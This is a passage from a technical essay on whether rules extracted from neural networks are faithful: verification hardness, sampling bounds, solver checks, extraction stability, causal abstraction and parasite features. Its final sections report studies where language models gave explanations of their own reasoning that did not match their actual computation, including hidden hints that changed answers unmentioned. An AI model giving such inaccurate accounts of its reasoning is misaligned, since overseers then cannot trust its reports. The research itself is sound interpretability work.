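value of a clause = f(sum of its three values)

output = ReLU(sum of the clause values − number of clauses + 1).

With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both clauses have the value 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 1. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause has the value 0, and so does the output. Fractional inputs can't produce a false solution, because "a" and "not a" never both have positive values. The output can therefore reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has none. Anyone who could always check such rules quickly could solve every such puzzle quickly. Wurm showed that checking consistency or exhaustiveness is at least as hard in the worst case.

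Despite the theorem, checking a rule on a particular trained network may be quick. A single guessed input may refute the rule, or a rough calculation may prove it if the network's outputs stay far from breaking it. But every known method is very slow on some networks, so practical checkers have a time limit and sometimes give no answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar construction for testing the checkers. It turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so a wrong verdict reveals a bug in the checker.

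### Checking by sample

A check that needs less computation compares the rule with the network on random inputs. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% for n = 10,000 and p = 0.03%, so if the rule and the network agree on all 10,000 inputs, the disagreement rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. In general, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million inputs.

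Only inputs that meet an if-then rule's condition test the rule. If the condition holds for 1% of inputs, a sample of 10,000 tests the rule about 100 times. Even if the rule never fails in those tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3%. The inputs must also be new, because a rule chosen to fit one sample will usually match that sample better than it matches other samples.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, defines an Anchor's precision relative to a stated way of drawing inputs. Among those inputs that meet the Anchor's conditions, it is the share that get the same answer.

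Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how much a rule's estimated precision depends on the inputs used to test it. They trained small networks, with about 25 units per layer, to predict income, reoffending and loan outcomes, and computed Anchors for 300 inputs per task. The Anchor program estimated an average precision of about 0.99 from its own samples. The team then translated each network into a logical formula and estimated the precision over all possible combinations of feature values. The two estimates differed by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.13 for loans, and the Anchor program's estimates were generally too high.

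This count gives every combination the same weight, including ones that no real person has, so the Anchors may fail less often for real people. When the team counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps fell to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

### When high fidelity means little

Suppose a network answers "no" to 950 of 1,000 loan applications and "yes" to 50. The rule "always no" has 95% fidelity, but it doesn't show what the network's answers depend on. The table compares this rule with two invented sets of extracted rules.

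| Rules | Fidelity | Match where the network answers "no" | Match where it answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Set A | 97.0% | 98.9% | 60% |
| Set B | 94.5% | 94.7% | 90% |

Set B has the lowest fidelity, but it reproduces 45 of the network's 50 "yes" answers. It also answers "yes" to 50 applications that the network rejects, so only 47% of its "yes" answers match the network's, compared with 75% for set A. Which set is better depends on the purpose, which overall fidelity doesn't take into account.

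Anyone who publishes extracted rules should report their fidelity for each class and, for comparison, the fidelity of a trivial rule that always predicts the most common class. Fidelities of about 90% on MB-HIST, for instance, may be no better than the trivial rule's, because 91.3% of the samples belong to one class.

For a single rule, we also need to report coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. *Nothing Else Matters* points out that a rule can be perfectly precise but useless if its conditions are so specific that only one input meets them. Adding conditions never raises coverage and makes a rule harder to read, so we should also report the number of conditions.

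### Proving a rule with a solver

A solver can check whether a rule holds for every possible input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used one on boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. They translated the model into a logical formula and had the solver search for a counterexample, an input that meets a rule's conditions but for which the model's answer differs from the rule's. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for all inputs.

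In one example, a tiny model sorts animals into seven classes. It computes a score for each class from a single yes-or-no feature and picks the class with the highest score. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the Anchor for this answer is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The hair and teeth conditions are also irrelevant, because the model doesn't use those features.

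The solver-based method replaced the Anchor with "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". This rule is easy to confirm by hand. Under these conditions, the score for "reptile" is at least −0.0445, and no other class scores above −0.0537.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the Anchors for every distinct input in five datasets. The table also gives the average number of conditions in the Anchors and in rules the solver proved.

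| Prediction task | Anchors with a counterexample | Conditions per Anchor | Conditions per proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan outcome | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit risk | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

An Anchor is only supposed to hold for most inputs, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. The percentages show how rarely Anchors are exact rules, not how often they mislead users. Exact rules are also longer. In the credit task, a proved rule has about four times as many conditions as an Anchor.

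### What solvers can handle in neural networks

For ReLU networks, most checkers combine rough bounds with case distinctions. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the rule is "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is below 1.5". Each unit outputs at most 1, so the rough bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The checker then splits the problem into two cases. The second unit outputs 0 if x is at least 0, and the first outputs 0 if x is negative, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases and the rule holds. Splitting on every unit would double the number of cases each time, so checkers need good bounds to limit the number of splits.

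De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how the time grows with network size. Their method looks for a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantees the network's answer even when all the other pixels change slightly. With 20 or 100 ReLU units, it averaged 14 to 48 seconds per image. With about 25,000 units, it took 45 minutes for handwritten digits and 2.5 hours for small photographs. With 230,000 units, it took 4 and 7 hours.

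On the larger networks, the method found no counterexamples, so it couldn't show that any of the fixed pixels mattered. De Palma and colleagues changed the method to let undecided pixels vary as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This cut the time from 4 hours to 74 minutes, but an average of 249 of the 784 pixels in a digit remained undecided.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is faster because it uses only rough bounds. For one traffic-sign network, it took 7.4 seconds per image and left 322 input values fixed, while an exact method took 185 seconds and left 338. The guarantee is equally strong, but the fixed set may include values that could safely vary. The paper also gives the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, trained on small photographs.

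These guarantees cover small changes to a single image, whereas most extracted rules cover a wide range of inputs. The 2026 competition included some wide-ranging rules, mainly for small networks, such as a group of 45 used to give aircraft advice on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the checks on it concerned altered pixels in given images. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation.

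Solvers are still far from being able to check trigger phrases, as the competition's text task shows. In that task, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The solver has to prove that every point in a box around the numbers for several rephrasings of a sentence gets the same class. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new rephrasing could fall outside the box. A proof that a language model treats every question containing "how many" as numeric would have to cover the whole model and sentences of any length.

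Even a completed proof usually applies to a network that calculates exactly, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers may be a counterexample in one program and not in another. Ladner and colleagues ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment to make the verdicts reproducible, but acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem.

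### Do repeated extractions give the same rules?

Methods that extract rules from a model's outputs on random inputs can produce different rules each time. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that an extracted tree may depend more on the sampled inputs than on the model.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) measured this by extracting rules 100 times from the same model, a random forest rather than a neural network, using 1,000 new artificial inputs each time. It counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed. The table shows how often the most common tree appeared, first with 1,000 inputs and then with a number chosen to make the result stable.

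| Data and form of the rules | 1,000 inputs | Enough inputs for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, trees | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography, rule lists | 21% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, trees | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, rule lists | 33% | 100% |

The lower figures somewhat exaggerate the instability. The two most common mammography trees, which together made up 64% of the results, differed only in the age group tested at one of the last splits.

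To choose the number of inputs, Zhou and colleagues compared the best candidate with each rival. Let d be the difference in their average loss, which measures how badly each matches the forest, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference across single inputs. The probability that a new sample reverses the order of two candidates is below 5% if

n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d².

With σ = 0.2 and d = 0.01, this takes about 2,200 inputs. Halving d raises the number to about 8,700, so near-ties take many more inputs to resolve. The experiments stopped at 100,000 inputs. When two candidates match the model almost equally well, publishing both may be more informative than sampling until one is clearly better. Stability also doesn't guarantee fidelity, because a method that always extracted the rule "always no" would be stable whether or not that rule matched the model.

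A rule extracted from one network may not hold after retraining, because the new network may work differently. Zhou and colleagues kept their forest fixed, so they didn't test this. The results for sequence networks are mixed. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers to find the most frequent letter, and all ten yielded the same program. But one of the five translation networks that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied used the full stop as its off switch instead of the end marker. A rule that names the end marker would be wrong for that network, even if the extraction method were perfect. To tell such differences from sampling noise, one has to extract rules several times from each network before comparing networks.

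## Does a rule that matches the network's answers describe its computation?

Even a rule that a solver has proved for every input leaves open how the network arrives at its answers. Two small networks from the appendix of the integrated gradients paper make this easy to check. Sundararajan and colleagues define them as

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

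If x₁ is at least 1, both formulas reduce to ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). If x₁ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is never positive, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore give the same output for every input, but their first hidden units have different values.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First hidden unit of f | First hidden unit of g | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
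| (2, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The argument from this example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two networks can give the same output for every input and compute it in different steps.
2. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same description for both.
3. A description of the steps that is true of one network is false of the other.
4. Such a method therefore can't establish which steps a network uses, even if its rules have perfect fidelity.

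The second premise applies to every pedagogical method and to integrated gradients. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both f and g. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the hidden units, score the two networks differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault, since training might produce either network depending on the random starting weights. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to explain the output, but someone who wants to know the steps of the computation needs a method that gives different results for f and g.

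The third premise is the most open to dispute, because whether it is true depends on how detailed the description is. "Subtract 1 and any positive x₂ from x₁, and replace a negative result with 0" fits both networks. It would be false of one of them only if it also specified whether the 1 is subtracted before or after the first hidden unit. People who disagree about whether two networks work in the same way may only be describing them at different levels of detail.

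### Copies that fail on new inputs

If two networks give the same answer on every possible input, the difference in their steps has no effect until someone changes one of them. For larger networks, though, people usually test agreement on a sample of inputs, and a rule that uses different steps from the network may give different answers on inputs outside it.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. The first layer appeared to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that still needed closing. They then simplified the second layer's attention. One simplification kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. Another replaced each query and key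 with the centre of its cluster, much like older methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks.

With four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. It was often wrong on new patterns, while the original was still almost perfect. The simplified attention captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and these seem to be enough for familiar patterns. A version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

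A third simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Anyone who studied this copy would overestimate the network instead of underestimating it, as they would with the other two copies.

The team found similar gaps in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head behaved like the induction heads that do such copying in language models. Deeper nesting in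 Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

One likely cause is that an important feature can account for little of the variation in a network's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two main directions of its activations preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance unless at least four directions were kept.

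Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplifications to a wider range of inputs might close part of the gap, but this would require knowing in advance which new inputs will turn up. Their simplified copies changed only one layer's attention or a single head. A short list of if-then rules replaces far more of the network, so I expect its agreement with the network to be at least as fragile.

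### Two ways to add on a clock

People made the copies above, but networks trained on the same task and data may also learn different steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. It used 59 numbers instead of 12. Its one-layer transformers learned to place the numbers on circles.

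In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacing.

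For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and an angle w between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, unless the extra factor is zero. The Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In a network whose attention was fixed at equal weights, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer hardly depended on a − b, as the Clock formula predicts.

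These two networks are easier to tell apart than f and g, because someone who sees all the scores can distinguish them without looking inside. But most pedagogical methods record only the answers, which aren't enough to distinguish the two networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped the hidden units that use the same circle and studied each group as a whole, instead of studying the units one at a time. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock and a Pizza, these groups arranged the inputs in nearly identical discs, the shape that the Pizza algorithm produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again very similar, though the small difference between them was statistically significant. They conclude that the Clock is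 possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), treats both designs as one abstract procedure with low-level differences. Each circle narrows the answer to numbers at regular intervals, for example about four apart, and only one answer fits all the circles. At that level of detail the two networks do the same thing, just as one description fitted both f and g. The finer dispute, which the answers alone can't settle, is about how the network combines a and b on each circle. The similar discs are strong evidence against a pure Clock. But Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference in how the scores depend on a − b, and anyone proposing one shared algorithm would still have to explain it.

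### Changing a value inside the network

A causal intervention on a hidden unit does separate f from g. If we give both networks the input (3, 1) and set each network's first hidden unit to 2, the output of f drops to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The output of g stays at 2 − 1 = 1 because its unit already had the value 2.

Causal abstraction extends this idea to whole algorithms by testing whether a network and a proposed algorithm respond the same way when someone changes their internal values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One proposed algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

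In the input AABC, only the left pair matches, and in DEFF, only the right pair does, so the answer to both is "no". If the algorithm runs on AABC but uses the left-pair result from DEFF, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". If the network follows this algorithm, copying the corresponding activations from the DEFF run into the AABC run should also change the network's answer to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

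This is a harder test than fidelity, because the expected answer can be one that the network gave in neither run. It also requires knowing which activations hold the result for the left pair. That result may be spread over many units, so researchers usually train a mapping that converts the activations into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates. The mapping is usually a rotation, trained to make as many swaps as possible produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

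### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that were always right. They then matched each unit in these circuits to logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete readings, each of which assigns a gate to every unit.

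They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR has many formulas, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They picked two formulas and searched for groups of units that passed every swap. The search succeeded for both formulas and found 159 different assignments of units in total.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both counts, perhaps because fewer units were available for each gate.

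The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The same formula in two places counts as two explanations, and XOR has only four input combinations, so even a perfect score reflects few distinct facts. But the problem also arose in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

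### When the mapping does the work

A trained mapping can also pass the test by performing the algorithm's computation itself. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that produces it. Roughly, the mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to values that produce the required answer.

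The experiments included networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names recur. With a complex mapping, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

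Two controls could detect this kind of false success. One is to repeat the search on an untrained network, where a high score would show that the mapping is too powerful. The other is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex mapping failed.

Restricting the search to linear mappings isn't a sufficient remedy, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026). In *Parasite Features*, they describe a mapping that connects two unrelated directions in a network, one that carries information the network doesn't use for the task and another that controls the output. The restriction might still exclude little of importance in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in a non-linear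 form, although smaller networks do.

Their thought experiment uses an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. Suppose one extra unit records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. Let this unit be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let a second number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, determine the verb. "The man" then has the activations (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1). A mapping may select the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. Copying only the diagonal part from "the woman" to "the man" adds (3, 3) and gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model chooses "are".

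The swap makes the model appear to use a woman's gender to choose a plural verb, which it never does. The gender unit supplied the difference between the two sentences, and the mapping carried that difference to the number that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

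Copying whole units or attention heads, without a trained mapping, avoids this error. Copying the gender unit alone would then have no effect on the verb. But copying whole units may be too crude when a network spreads a variable over many of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between two causal models does not establish where each variable is located, unless one also specifies which internal parts correspond to which variable.

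### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address a smaller problem by testing whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The score is 0 if this is always true and 1 if it is true only half the time, in which case the comparison can't tell the networks apart.

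To test whether the score could be trusted, they built six transformers by hand, so they already knew the algorithm each one used. Each transformer checks whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, each in a different way, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each transformer they generated 100 variants that were right at least 96% of the time. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

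All six give nearly the same answers, so fidelity could hardly distinguish them. The intermediate scores also suggest that "the same algorithm" can be a matter of degree, which may be the most sensible way to treat the Clock and the Pizza.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task with names. The average was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The comparison is weaker evidence than the permutation test, because models in one family also share training data and much of their design, either of which could make their activations similar. The method also requires knowing which parts don't matter, and that knowledge came from the same kind of circuit search that produced so many answers for XOR.

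### Rules that a language model states about itself

An easier way to get a rule from a language model is to ask for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such answer with the steps they traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. But when the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

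The school method always gives the correct sum, so it would have high fidelity as a rule about the model's answers to easy additions, but it doesn't describe the steps the team found. The model probably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to do addition separately. The team's account is also an approximation, because it relies on a more readable substitute for part of the model. Two-digit addition is also one of the tasks with parasite features, so a trained linear mapping might seem to find a carried digit even if the model never carries.

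In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The stated reasons often failed even to identify which inputs mattered. The researchers could show this by changing the input, without access to the models' internals.

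*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as flats, according to randomly chosen weights for features like size and price. They never told the model the weights, but its reports of how much each feature mattered matched its choices fairly well, and further training improved the reports. The reported weights are a rule about which options the model prefers, and they would be equally correct whatever steps the model used to combine the features.

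### When matching answers is enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to explaining a network with a readable model extracted from it. If the readable model always matched the network, it could replace the network. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the network's answer in one case in ten. Even when the answers match, the two may use different features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, with a model that depended on race. Rudin points out that this doesn't prove that COMPAS itself depends on race, because the score may use age in a way that the approximation missed. Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, readable models are usually about as accurate as any other, so people who make high-stakes decisions should train one from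 the start.

The results for extracted rules support this only in part. A Naive Bayes model trained directly on film reviews did better than phrases extracted from an LSTM. For heart disease, however, the tree that Trepan extracted from a network classified more patients correctly than an ordinary tree. A hospital could still follow Rudin's advice by using the extracted tree and discarding the network. The advice helps little with translation or open-ended questions, where no readable model performs nearly as well as the networks.

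Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it serves its purpose. Whether matching the network's answers is enough then depends on the purpose. It is enough if the rule will replace the network, since a replacement only has to be accurate on new cases. It is also enough for showing an applicant which change would have turned a refusal into an approval, provided the rule matches the network on both versions of the application. A regulator who needs to know that a network never approves loans above some limit can rely on a solver's proof, because the requirement concerns only the network's answers.

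Using a rule to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs is riskier. The prediction is better supported if the rule also passes tests that intervene inside the network, but testing the rule on some of the new inputs is a more direct check.

Repairing a network requires knowing where its steps take place. Suppose someone wants f and g to respond to smaller values of x₁, starting at 0.5 instead of 1 when x₂ is 0. They have to change the output unit's bias in f and the first hidden unit's bias in g. The rule "the output is positive when x₁ exceeds 1 + ReLU(x₂)" is true of both networks, so it doesn't show which bias to change.
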